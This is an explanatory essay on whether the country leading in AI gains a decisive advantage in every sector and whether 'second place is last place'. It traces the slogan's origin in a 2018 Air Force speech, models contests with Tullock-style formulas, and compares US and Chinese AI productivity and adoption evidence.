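# Does leading in AI bring a decisive advantage in every sector, and is second place last place?

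## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

American officials, generals and journalists commonly describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China. This description often comes with two claims, that the leading country will have an advantage in nearly every industry and that the country in second place will gain nothing. A US Air Force general made the second claim in July 2018, saying that "second place might as well be last place". Politicians have since made both claims more bluntly. In September 2026 a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, and he answered that whoever wins AI wins.

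It is unclear in both claims what a country has to lead in. It could be the quality of its best AI models, the computing power it owns, the share of its firms that use AI, or its military use of AI, and a country can rank first on one of these and fourth on another. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model can stop being a frontier model without getting worse, because better ones are released. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users through an economy, or from one country to others.

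In a 1995 paper, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described three properties of general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity: many sectors use them, they keep improving for a long time, and they make invention in those sectors more productive. The electric motor, for example, made factory owners more inventive once they worked out that they could lay out their machines differently. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz put AI in roughly this class, likening it more to the combustion engine or electricity than to any specific weapon. The third property complicates the claim that leading in AI brings a decisive advantage in every sector, because much of the gain comes from people who use the technology and invent around it, and they need not live in the country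 that makes the best version.

### Jamieson's speech

The general was VeraLinn "Dash" Jamieson, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). She spoke on July 26, 2018, at an Air Force Association breakfast on Capitol Hill, where she promoted the "Next Generation ISR Dominance Flight Plan." The plan would shift the work of sifting sensor data from large numbers of people toward machines.

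Her reasons were mostly about the Air Force. In remarks reported by C4ISRNET, a military technology publication, she said American forces had spent twenty years fighting extremist groups that had inferior technology and had not prepared for a high-end opponent, while China and Russia had announced that they meant to lead in AI. She said those in the lead would control tools able to "analyze more information in more ways than we ever thought possible" and would plan better as a result. She declared the existing process for making sense of intelligence (processing, exploitation and dissemination, or PED) dead, and proposed a replacement in which software fuses data from many sensors and analysts turn the result into decisions. Her goal was "decision advantage", the ability to understand and decide faster than an enemy.

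The fullest version of the famous line is in Defense Daily, and it is milder than the slogan. Right after saying that second place might as well be last, Jamieson explained that those at the forefront of "adopting and developing digital applications" would enjoy new advantages over those who lag behind. She put adopting first, and her examples were advanced analytics, machine learning, virtual reality and cloud computing, so she was talking about a range of digital tools and who uses them. More than one country can also be at the forefront. Taken alone, her explanation is consistent with the two or three keenest adopters all doing well while everyone else suffers.

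A week later she repeated the idea, but limited it to military intelligence. The U.S. Air Force's press release *Air Force charts course for next generation ISR dominance* quoted her on August 2 as saying, "in this realm, if you're not first, you're last." The plan was unveiled the same day, according to Defense & Aerospace Report's *Mitchell Institute’s Deptula on USAF’s Next-Gen ISR Dominance Flight Plan* (2018). It is debatable whether the idea holds even in military intelligence, but that is a much narrower question than whether it holds for the economy.

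### The spending figures

Jamieson also gave two figures that others later repeated. *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (Pawlyk, 2018) has the exact wording: "total spending on artificial intelligence systems in China" was an estimated $12 billion in 2017 and would grow to at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson added, "Go compare what we're spending to what China is spending."

That comparison was hard to make because the American figure varies several-fold depending on what counts as AI. Pawlyk put the Pentagon's own AI effort at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the same article cites the research firm Govini, which attributed about $2.4 billion to AI, roughly a third of the $7.4 billion the Pentagon spent on emerging technologies in fiscal 2017.

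People in Washington soon took the $70 billion to be Chinese government spending alone. MIT Technology Review called the figure's origin "something of a mystery" and wrote that it had fed a fear of losing an AI arms race, but the magazine also described the number as what the Chinese government would spend. Jamieson had not mentioned government money or research and development.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, made the best later check. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, started from the Chinese finance ministry's accounts for 2018 and estimated what share of each kind of research went to AI:

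- For basic research they searched grant descriptions and arrived at 1 to 3 percent.
- For applied research and development they read the government's calls for project proposals and arrived at 3 to 10 percent.
- For the military they had almost nothing to go on. They took the science spending that the ministry had not itemized, supposed that all of it might be military and that about 60 percent of it was research and development, and applied an AI share of 1 to 10 percent.

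The total came to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold had very little confidence in that range as a measurement, but much more confidence that the true figure was not in the tens of billions. One of their inputs, China's reported spending on civilian public research and development across all fields, was only $63.3 billion in 2018. For the popular reading of Jamieson's forecast to come true, spending on AI alone would have had to exceed that entire budget within two years.

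Acharya and Arnold acknowledge in an endnote that none of this refutes Jamieson. She spoke of total spending, which could include private companies, and never published her method. They also allowed that state-backed investment funds might have put another $2 billion to $8 billion into AI businesses in 2018, so $12 billion for public and private spending together is not absurd. Nobody outside her office can test the $70 billion forecast. The Science & Technology Policy Institute, part of the Institute for Defense Analyses, counted only $138 million of AI-focused money in three Chinese funding programs, while CSET's approach gave $211 million to $452 million for the same programs. The institute concluded that the data did not permit a credible overall estimate.

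### How "every sector" joined the slogan

Four days after the breakfast, the technology news site The Next Web (TNW) published *China set to leapfrog US in the AI race* (2018). The article ends with the claim, credited to "the experts", that whichever country comes out ahead in AI will gain an edge "in nearly every sector and industry". The next sentence is Jamieson's line about second place. A reader could easily take his line as support for the experts' claim, and as a comment on the whole economy.

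It is unclear who the experts were. The article draws on Jamieson, on a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who thought the United States would lose for lack of resources, and on a new study by Horowitz, Elsa Kania, Gregory Allen and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Jamieson's reported remarks were about military intelligence and the professor's quoted words concern China's commitment, so only the study remains as a possible source of the claim.

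CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) does not make the claim. The closest it comes is saying that leading in AI could be critical to leading economically, and that the countries in front would have "a leg up in the global economy." It uses the phrase "nearly every aspect" twice, once for the military technologies that electricity improved and once for the parts of national security that AI could transform. Both times the phrase describes how widely people can use a technology, not how widely its leading country wins.

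Horowitz and his co-authors noted that Britain's early start in the first Industrial Revolution gave it a lead that others needed decades to close, and they warned that falling behind in AI would put America's economic and military position at risk. They thought companies ahead in particular uses of AI could gain a lot, especially where others couldn't match the computing power required.

They questioned how long such gains last. "It is rare for countries to get sustainable advantages in raw technology categories," they wrote, and rarer still with broad enabling technologies such as electricity. Their exception was stealth aircraft, a discrete technology with only military uses, which gave the United States an advantage for about a generation. They expected the length of any advantage in AI to depend on how easily others could copy the technology. Image recognition has an obvious commercial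 market, so companies everywhere would develop it and armies would adopt it from them. Software for managing a battle has no such market, so it might stay exclusive for longer. They also noted that training a powerful system takes a great deal of computing, which could limit who builds one, but the trained system is software and can spread.

They also distinguished inventing a technology from using it, and thought that users had historically done better than inventors. Their example is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented. Because that navy was the world's best at fighting with battleships, it saw the carrier as a platform for planes that would spot targets for battleships. The United States and Japan understood that it was a floating airfield. A country that was second to invent something could still be first to use it properly, which is close to the opposite of the slogan.

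Axios' *Unlocking AI could upend geopolitics* took a different message from the same study, reporting that the winner of the contest might have to share influence with smaller nations such as Israel, Russia or Singapore. That is a reasonable reading, since the study predicted a contest with many players and said capital-rich countries with small populations might gain the most relative to their size. But the study left the question open, and Allen also told Axios that China could develop a lasting first-mover advantage.

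### The slogan before and after 2018

The idea was already familiar when Jamieson spoke. On September 1, 2017, Russian president Vladimir Putin gave an open lesson for the start of the school year. Organizers expected more than a million children to watch online, according to Kremlin.ru's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). He told the students that AI was the future of all humankind, with colossal opportunities and threats that were hard to predict. He then said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," as quoted in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017).

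People who repeat that sentence usually leave out what Putin said next. He added that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge with other nations, as the Associated Press reported in *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence* (2017). The offer is open to doubt, but in context the remark was at least partly a warning about what a single leader could do. Jamieson cited it at her breakfast as "an insight to where Putin wants to go."

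Soldiers have mostly limited the claim to the battlefield. John Murray is a retired general who led the Army Futures Command, which develops the US Army's future forces. He told Osborn (2024) that AI would be on the next major battlefield "and you don't want to get there second," but he did not suggest that second was the same as last. He gave concrete reasons, such as software that identifies targets more reliably than a young tank gunner.

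Civilian policymakers have broadened the claim. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing a race for "global dominance". Its introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprinted with comments, says the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits." The government's summary page, *AI Action Plan*, has "security" in place of "military". Both versions claim broad benefits and tie them to the size of a whole industry and its users, rather than to having the best model.

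By 2026, US leaders were mostly making the claim without qualification. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles economic relations with China, told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", a greater risk than safety or lost jobs (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he went further and said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). Within days, at his golf resort in Ireland, Trump responded to a recent call by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for the industry to slow down. Trump said America was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

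Bessent's tone had softened by November. He described a new dialogue with Beijing on testing advanced models and reporting serious incidents, though with no commitment to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Someone who literally believed that nothing would matter after a Chinese win could still want such talks, but holding them means assuming that both countries will be around, with powerful AI, for some time.

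### Four claims in one

Put together, the slogan and the sentence about industries contain four claims, and each can be true or false without the others.

1. The advantage is broad. The leader in AI gains in most industries, and perhaps in war, as well as in AI itself.
2. The advantage is large. It is enough to decide who wins markets or battles, where a gain of a percent or two would not be.
3. The advantage lasts. Rivals cannot copy or buy their way level before the leader has turned its head start into something permanent.
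4. The runner-up gains no more than countries further behind.

If slightly better AI made a country slightly more productive in every industry, the first claim would hold but the second would fail. If the country gained a very large advantage for six months and lost all of it in the seventh, the third would fail. These three claims compare the leader with everybody else, while the fourth compares second place with third, tenth and fiftieth. If the leader gained 100 units, the runner-up 70 and the country in tenth place 5, the leader might well have a broad, large and lasting advantage, but second place would still be far better than last.

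TNW and the Action Plan assert the first claim. Bessent's September remarks depend on at least the second, and probably the third. The fourth made the slogan memorable, but it has been given the least supporting argument. In the reported parts of her speech, Jamieson gave several reasons why leading is good, but none why the country in second place should fare as badly as the country in last.

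## What would have to be true for second place to be no better than last?

For second place to be no better than last, the whole reward would have to go to whoever comes first, however close the others were. In an election for a single seat, a losing candidate with 49 percent of the vote gets nothing, the same as one with 2 percent. A company that completes an invention a week after a rival has patented it may be unable to sell it. Other rewards depend on how well each competitor does. A farmer who harvests nine tons of wheat can eat or sell all nine, even if a neighbor harvests ten, and is much better off than someone who harvests two. Most trade is closer to farming in this respect, and the second-best bakery in town usually sells plenty of bread.

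Second place would be no better than last if AI worked like an election, where only the winner takes office. Some uses of AI probably do work that way and many don't, so it helps to have a way of describing the cases in between.

### How sharply a contest favors the stronger side

Economists use a formula called the contest success function. If two rivals have strengths a and b, the first rival's result is

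p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

where m sets how sharply the contest favors the stronger side. Gordon Tullock devised it to study rent-seeking, in which people spend money to win a favor (a license, say) and produce nothing. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same idea covers battles, elections, strikes, lawsuits and even rivalry between siblings. The formula is not just a convenient guess, since Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya found that four different kinds of theoretical argument all lead to it.

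Suppose the leader is 10 percent stronger, so that a is 110 and b is 100.

- At m = 1, the leader wins 52 percent of the time (110 divided by 210).
- At m = 10, the leader wins 72 percent of the time. The ratio of 1.1, raised to the tenth power, is about 2.6, and 2.6 divided by 3.6 is 0.72.
- At m = 50, the leader wins 99 percent of the time.

As m goes to infinity, the stronger side always wins, however small its lead. Hirshleifer noted that the standard equations of military combat assume this.

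So the slogan requires a very high m if the lead is small, but a lower m is enough if the lead is large. A side with twice its rival's strength wins 99 percent of the time at m = 7, so people who expect an enormous AI lead can believe something close to the slogan without believing that every contest is as harsh on second place as an election.

For AI, m varies by sector. In a battle, Hirshleifer thought, a side gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. In a market where customers want different things, a product that is 10 percent better might attract only a few more of them. Growth in living standards is barely a contest, because one country's better hospitals don't make another country's worse. The claim that the leader wins in every sector and second place is worthless requires m to be high nearly everywhere, including in sectors where countries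 barely compete.

The number p can be either a chance of winning the whole prize or a share of it. A p of 48 percent might mean 48 percent of sales in a market, but in a patent race it means a 48 percent chance of getting everything. *Essays on the Theory of Conflict* models such a race, in which the players try for a breakthrough each round until someone succeeds. The less likely a breakthrough is in any one round, the closer the odds come to Tullock's formula. A race can therefore have an all-or-nothing prize and a low m. Second place is as bad as last once the race is over, but a company that is slightly behind before then still has an almost even chance of winning. Governments deciding what to do about a small AI lead are making that decision before the race is over, when m matters most.

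Hirshleifer also proposed a rival formula, in which the result depends on the difference between the two strengths and not on their ratio:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(b − a)))

Here k, like m, sets how decisive a lead is. With k at 0.04, a side with 110 against 100 wins 60 percent of the time, and a side with 1,100 against 1,000 wins 98 percent. Under Tullock's formula, the odds are the same in both contests. So if both countries multiply their investment in AI by ten, the same percentage lead could become far more decisive or matter exactly as much as before, depending on which formula fits AI better, and that isn't obvious.

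Under the difference formula, a loser can also keep something. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more commits about 66 units of effort. The other side's best response is to make no effort, and it still ends up with about 7 percent of the prize. Hirshleifer expected results like this where the weaker side has refuges, where information is poor, or where the winner gets tired or distracted. Even a victor who meets no resistance has to spend effort finding and carrying off the spoils.

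### Comparing second with tenth

In a race between two countries, second place is last place by simple counting, so testing the slogan's literal wording takes a larger field.

Tullock's formula extends to any number of rivals. Each rival's share of the prize, or chance of winning it, is its strength raised to the power m, divided by the sum of all the rivals' strengths raised to the same power. For ten countries with strengths of 110, 100, 90 and so on down to 20, the results are as follows.

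| m | First | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 15% | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 63% | 24% | 9% | almost 0 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.8% | 0.004% | almost 0 |

At m = 10, the leader gets most of the prize, but second place is still much better than last. The runner-up gets nearly three times as much as the country in third place and vastly more than the country in tenth. The claim that second place is last place is nearly true only at m = 50, where every country except the leader gets less than 1 percent.

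Costs can make second place worse than last. In Hirshleifer's model, strengths are resources that contestants spend whether or not they win. If the prize is worth 1,000 and each country spends an amount equal to its strength, then at m = 50 the runner-up spends 100, gets back about 8 and loses 92, while the tenth country loses only 20. At m = 10, the runner-up gains about 145 after its spending. Real spending on AI is less risky than this, since data centers and trained engineers are useful even to a country that wins nothing with them.

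### When a rival's gain matters

Both formulas divide a prize of fixed size. But AI could make the prize much larger, and the runner-up might then grow richer while falling further behind. Scholars of international relations argued at length about whether a country should welcome that outcome. They call a country's own benefit its absolute gain, and its benefit compared with a rival's its relative gain.

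Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended realism, which starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them. A state may therefore refuse a deal that would make it richer because it fears that a rival will gain more. The realists' opponents, the liberal institutionalists, were more hopeful about cooperation because they assumed that states care mostly about their own returns.

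Suppose two countries have economies of 100 each, and AI raises the leader's to 140 and the runner-up's to 120. The runner-up's citizens are 20 percent better off. But if the two countries later fight over something, and their strength is proportional to the size of their economies, the runner-up's chance of winning has fallen from 50 percent to 46 percent at m = 1, and to 18 percent at m = 10. The same outcome can be good news or a serious danger for the runner-up, depending on how likely a fight is and how sharply it favors the stronger side.

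Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that states' concern for relative gains comes from the constraints they face. Earlier work had mostly assumed that realist and liberal states wanted different things. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, compares this to how economists explain companies' behavior. They assume that a monopolist and a company with many competitors both want profit, and they attribute the different behavior to the different situations. On this view, it is more useful to ask whether the situation America and China are in makes a rival's gain dangerous than whether they are the kind of countries that care about relative gains.

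A rival's gain is dangerous if the rival can turn it into force or believable threats of force. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) presents a model in which arms also influence how two states settle their disputes, so the stronger one can get its way without attacking. The model also has a feedback loop, because paying for deterrence makes peace worth less to the country that pays, which gives its rival more reason to arm.

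A rival's gain also matters when both sides want the same thing and its supply is fixed. Miller's example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed after the war of 1962. Whatever goodwill followed, India got less territory than it wanted. By contrast, if Chinese researchers used AI to invent a better cancer drug and sold it abroad, American patients would benefit even if Chinese companies made all the profit.

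The realists' best argument, as applied to AI, is that there may not be a next time. Scholars often defend cooperation with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither cheated. In Miller's version, each side loses 5 per round if both cheat and 1 if both cooperate, so over three rounds each loses 15 by cheating and 3 by cooperating. But Miller points out that if one side can eliminate the other, there may be no second round, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects AI to give its leader that power can accept the liberals' reasoning about repeated games and still think it doesn't apply.

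The number of countries matters too. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that relative gains hinder cooperation between two states, but found that the effect weakens as more states compete. One intuition is that a country that turns down a profitable deal with its main rival also falls behind all the others that accept one. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal replied with another proof that he said did not need those assumptions. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argued that the analysis still rested on two inaccurate assumptions. The result for many states is disputed, but both camps accept that the problem is real for two.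 Worry about relative gains is therefore easier to justify for the United States and China than for Japan or Brazil.

Even the realist case gives little support to the idea that second place is no better than last. If what counts is the ability to stand up to the leader, second place is much better. In the ten-country example, at m = 1, the runner-up would win a two-sided dispute with the leader 48 percent of the time and the tenth country 15 percent of the time. At m = 10, the runner-up would win 28 percent of the time and the tenth country almost never.

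### The conditions

Roughly four things would have to be true for the runner-up to do as badly as the countries far behind it, across the economy as well as in war.

1. Other countries cannot copy the leader's AI, or can do so only after it has stopped mattering.
2. They cannot get the benefits through trade, whether by renting the AI itself or by buying the cheaper goods and new medicines that it makes possible.
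3. Returns to the lead grow, so that being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead.
4. The leader is both willing and able to exclude others.

The slogan is alarming only if the first two conditions hold. Suppose instead that copying and buying AI were completely free. The second country and the tenth would then use the same AI and gain about equally from it, so second place would be no better than last. But both would also be nearly level with the leader, and the runner-up's only loss would be the money it spent developing AI it could have had for free.

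Without copying or trade, the runner-up still has its own AI. If that AI is 90 percent as good as the leader's, it can still run factories and help doctors, which a country with hardly any AI cannot do. But growing returns could widen the gap. Suppose the leader starts 10 percent ahead and the ratio between the two countries is squared every year: 1.1 becomes 1.21, then 1.46, 2.14 and 4.59. After four years the leader wins 82 percent of contests even at m = 1, and the figure keeps rising. A lead that makes itself grow can therefore have the same effect as a high m. The most discussed way this could happen is AI that improves itself.

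Growing returns would make the runner-up lose contests, but its hospitals could still use AI. Where the benefits of AI don't depend on being ahead, the leader would have to take something away, for example by cutting off the supply of chips, sabotaging data centers or threatening war. It would need both the will and the power to do this to the country best placed to resist. Excluding foreigners from its own AI is easier, but companies that spend heavily on developing AI want as many paying customers as they can get.

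## Does a lead in AI models become a lead in nearly every industry?

The best argument that leading in AI models means leading in nearly every industry starts from the fact that almost every company writes or buys software, analyzes data, designs things and manages people, and that AI models can now do part of that work.

1. Nearly every industry contains tasks that AI can do. A carmaker, a bank and a hospital have little in common, but all of them employ programmers, analysts and people who write reports.
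2. Better models do more of these tasks and do them faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which AI usually raised productivity on a task by 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and by 15 to 30 percent in most workplace experiments.
3. Gains in one industry lower costs in others. Suppose every industry becomes 1 percent more productive, and half of its costs are purchases from other industries. Its own work gets 1 percent cheaper, then its supplies do, which saves another 0.5 percent, then its suppliers' supplies, and so on. The savings add up to 2 percent.
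4. AI speeds up research, so the gains keep coming. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, think this is already happening. They point to AI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.
5. The country with the best models gets all of this first, so its companies can pull ahead in one industry after another.

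There is good evidence that AI raises productivity on many tasks and helps with research. But other countries can rent or copy models, so the leader's advantage is only the gap between the best model and the best one a rival can get, which is currently a matter of months. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that China's labs are six to nine months behind American labs.

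### From a better model to more output

A factory in Qingdao, China, that makes front panels for washing machines has to scrap any panel that departs slightly from the design, and it now uses an AI programming system to improve precision. Before the system could work, 80 people spent a year collecting, cleaning and standardizing technical drawings, according to *대기업 3분의 1 이상 도입...中 제조업에 부는 AI 바람* (2026), a Korean-language report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The manager says the system shortens the development of each new order by about a week and saves more than 3 million yuan (roughly $400,000) a year. If each of the 80 people cost 100,000 yuan, it would take almost three years of savings to cover the preparation alone. A newer model might have cleaned the drawings faster, but someone would still have had to find them.

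Companies also have to learn how to use AI, and this can make them less productive at first. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that American firms fall into three groups (Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Most have not yet used AI on a large scale. Some have hired people to work out how to use it but produce no more than before. Perhaps 10 percent have worked it out and gained a lot. Furman is optimistic because he expects the other firms to follow, and he thinks they would gain even if the models never improved again.

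A technically good product can also take a long time to reach its users. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gives the example of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a speech recognition program that was already 95 percent accurate in 1997. Consumers barely benefited from it for the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems. The example comes from a July 2026 essay that Huxiu published in Chinese as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026).

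Other obstacles are mostly physical or regulatory. Regulators require new drugs to be tested in people, and designing a molecule faster with AI doesn't make patients respond to it sooner. Building a better-designed car still takes presses, tools, a paint shop and the electricity to run them.

Research has bottlenecks too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes work by the economist Charles Jones, who argues that the steps of research that are hard to improve will limit the gains from using AI in the other steps. Suppose a project is half computer work and half laboratory work. If the leader's AI makes the computer work instantaneous, the project takes 50 percent of the original time. If a follower's AI makes the computer work only ten times faster, its project takes 55 percent, so a large difference between the models makes only a small difference in how long the projects take.

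### Estimating the gain

Economists often estimate the effect of AI on productivity with a simple formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × cost saving on those tasks

If AI affects a tenth of all work, measured by cost, and makes it 20 percent cheaper, the economy becomes about 2 percent more productive.

Acemoglu used this method in 2024. He took about 20 percent of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that companies could profitably hand over 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He put the saving in labor costs at 27 percent. Labor makes up 57 percent of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving on them is about 15 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 percent over the decade. He then lowered this to about 0.55 percent because the evidence on cost savings came mostly from tasks that are easy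 for AI.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula that year and got a median estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year, about what Acemoglu expected over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two papers and traces the disagreement to their assumptions.

A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), estimates a still larger productivity gain of about 20 percent over a decade. It used experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks to measure how much more productive people become as models improve, and extended the trend ten years ahead. The estimate multiplies 19.9 percent of tasks by a productivity effect of 175.1 percent and a labor share of 57 percent.

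That figure is probably much too high. The calculation omits Acemoglu's 23 percent, so it assumes that companies will use AI for every exposed task. It also uses a productivity gain where the formula needs a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent. Someone who produces 175 percent more per hour cuts the labor cost of each unit by 64 percent. Using 64 percent in the formula lowers the answer to about 7 percent, and also restoring Acemoglu's 23 percent lowers it to 1.7 percent.

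But the 23 percent is a guess from before companies had capable AI agents. A revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that in October 2026 Acemoglu acknowledged that agents had arrived faster than he expected, though he still thought adoption was slow. In his July essay, he expected AI to completely take over less than 5 percent of work within ten years.

The formula also leaves out new products and faster research, where believers in AI expect the largest gains. This may be a serious omission. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American executives, found that the gains seem to come mainly through innovation and demand, and less through cost cutting. The executives also perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure.

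### What has happened to American output

If having the best AI models quickly brings economic benefits, those benefits should appear first in the United States, which has the best models. So far the clearest effect comes from building data centers. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate how much this buildout had raised GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. But he assumed that about 75 percent of this was imported, and imports don't add to American output. He estimated in November that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Including the effect of the stock market boom that came with it brings the total to about 0.6 percent.

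Furman's estimate covers the money people spend because of AI. It excludes any extra output from using AI, and he called the signs of that "debatable and not large".

Other economists disagree about those signs. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports that a Stanford economist argued in February that a productivity takeoff had begun, after productivity growth doubled in 2025. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas at first saw no effect in the national statistics but changed his mind in March, when the government revised the figures upward. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, think the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI.

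CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* gives the most sceptical reading. Output per hour grew about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and equipment can't explain, grew only 0.07 percent once the San Francisco Fed had removed the effect of working people and machines harder. One year of this statistic is noisy, and a revision could easily change it. Still, the dispute is over whether AI's effect on productivity is small or close to zero. If the best models in the world have so far added this little to American output, having slightly better models than China can't yet have added much.

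### Being late and using AI less

Furman expects American labor productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, well short of the 10 percent that he says some people in Silicon Valley hope for. If AI adds one percentage point a year, a country that gets the same tools nine months late misses three quarters of a year's gain and trails by about 0.75 percent. A country that gets the tools at once but adopts them half as deeply, and so gains only half a point a year, trails by about 5 percent after ten years.

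The table shows where a country that is second in AI models stands after ten years, compared with the leader.

| | AI adds 1 point a year | AI adds 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months late, equally deep use | 0.7% behind | 7% behind |
| On time, half as deep | 5% behind | 37% behind |
| Nine months late and half as deep | 5% behind | 39% behind |
| Nine months late, but the leader's use is half as deep | 4% ahead | 48% ahead |

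Being late leaves a country behind by a constant amount, while using AI shallowly leaves it further behind each year. In the last row of the table, the country with the second-best models overtakes the leader after about a year and a half.

The loss from a nine-month delay is ten times as large if AI adds ten points a year instead of one, so people who expect very fast progress have more reason to care about a delay of months. The example also assumes that the delay stays at nine months and that the leader gains nothing permanent during it, such as customers who never switch.

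### Which country uses AI more?

This question is hard to answer even for one country, because estimates of how many businesses use AI differ widely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports 78 percent for about the same period.

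The figures differ partly because the surveys count different things. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the last two weeks, and it counts every business equally, regardless of size. Weighting firms by employment raises its figure from 18 to 32 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The higher figure comes from asking senior executives about any current use. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that Crane, Green and Soto compared 16 surveys of American AI use at work from mid-2024 and found rates from about 5 to 40 percent.

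The Chinese figures are just as far apart. China's planning agency says AI has reached more than 80 percent of key industries, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), but the agency did not define what it was measuring. Ma and Wang (2026), in *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*, report lower figures from a government research center. In the first half of 2026, AI use in the key tasks of manufacturing was 34.2 percent, up 5.5 points from a year earlier. Only 10.6 percent of larger manufacturers used large AI models, which is the most informative of these figures about frontier AI.

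In 2024, the software company SAS asked companies in both countries the same questions, which gives a better comparison than setting 80 percent in China against 18 percent in the United States. According to SAS's *China leads world in GenAI usage while US leads in full implementation*, 83 percent of Chinese organizations and 65 percent of American ones used generative AI, but 24 percent of American organizations had fully implemented it, compared with 19 percent of Chinese ones. The figures are old for such a fast-moving technology.

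Later evidence from China also suggests wide but shallow use. The consultancy Accenture found in 2025 that 46 percent of Chinese firms used generative AI across their functions but only 9 percent got significant value from it, according to Yicai Global's *Fewer Than One in 10 Chinese Firms Translate AI Adoption Into Productivity*. McKinsey's head in China told Caixin Global (2026) that Chinese companies are the most active adopters but struggle to turn use into business value. American executives have the same trouble. This evidence doesn't show that either country uses AI half as deeply as the other, so it is unclear which, if either, is heading for the 5 percent gap.

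The Chinese government is trying hard to deepen AI use through its "AI Plus" program, begun in 2024. A State Council plan from August 2025 calls for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 in six areas of the economy and society. The government has since set up more than 30 national pilot bases, where companies can test AI in real industrial settings and turn what works into standards for others. Priorities for the next few years include mining, work at heights and disaster response.

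Many of these uses don't need a frontier model. On Mount Tai, the state power company uses AI to check drone photographs of transmission lines for 12 kinds of defect. It found 31 potential hazards in the scenic area this year, and an employee told Xinhua that inspections had become seven times more efficient. The company would probably gain little from an American model released nine months later, but a Chinese power company that still sends people up mountains to inspect lines is missing most of the benefit.

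### Industry by industry

The United States leads in AI models, software, cloud computing and finance, and probably still in drugs. China leads in manufacturing, electric cars and building power plants. Even where the United States leads an industry, its AI models are often not the reason.

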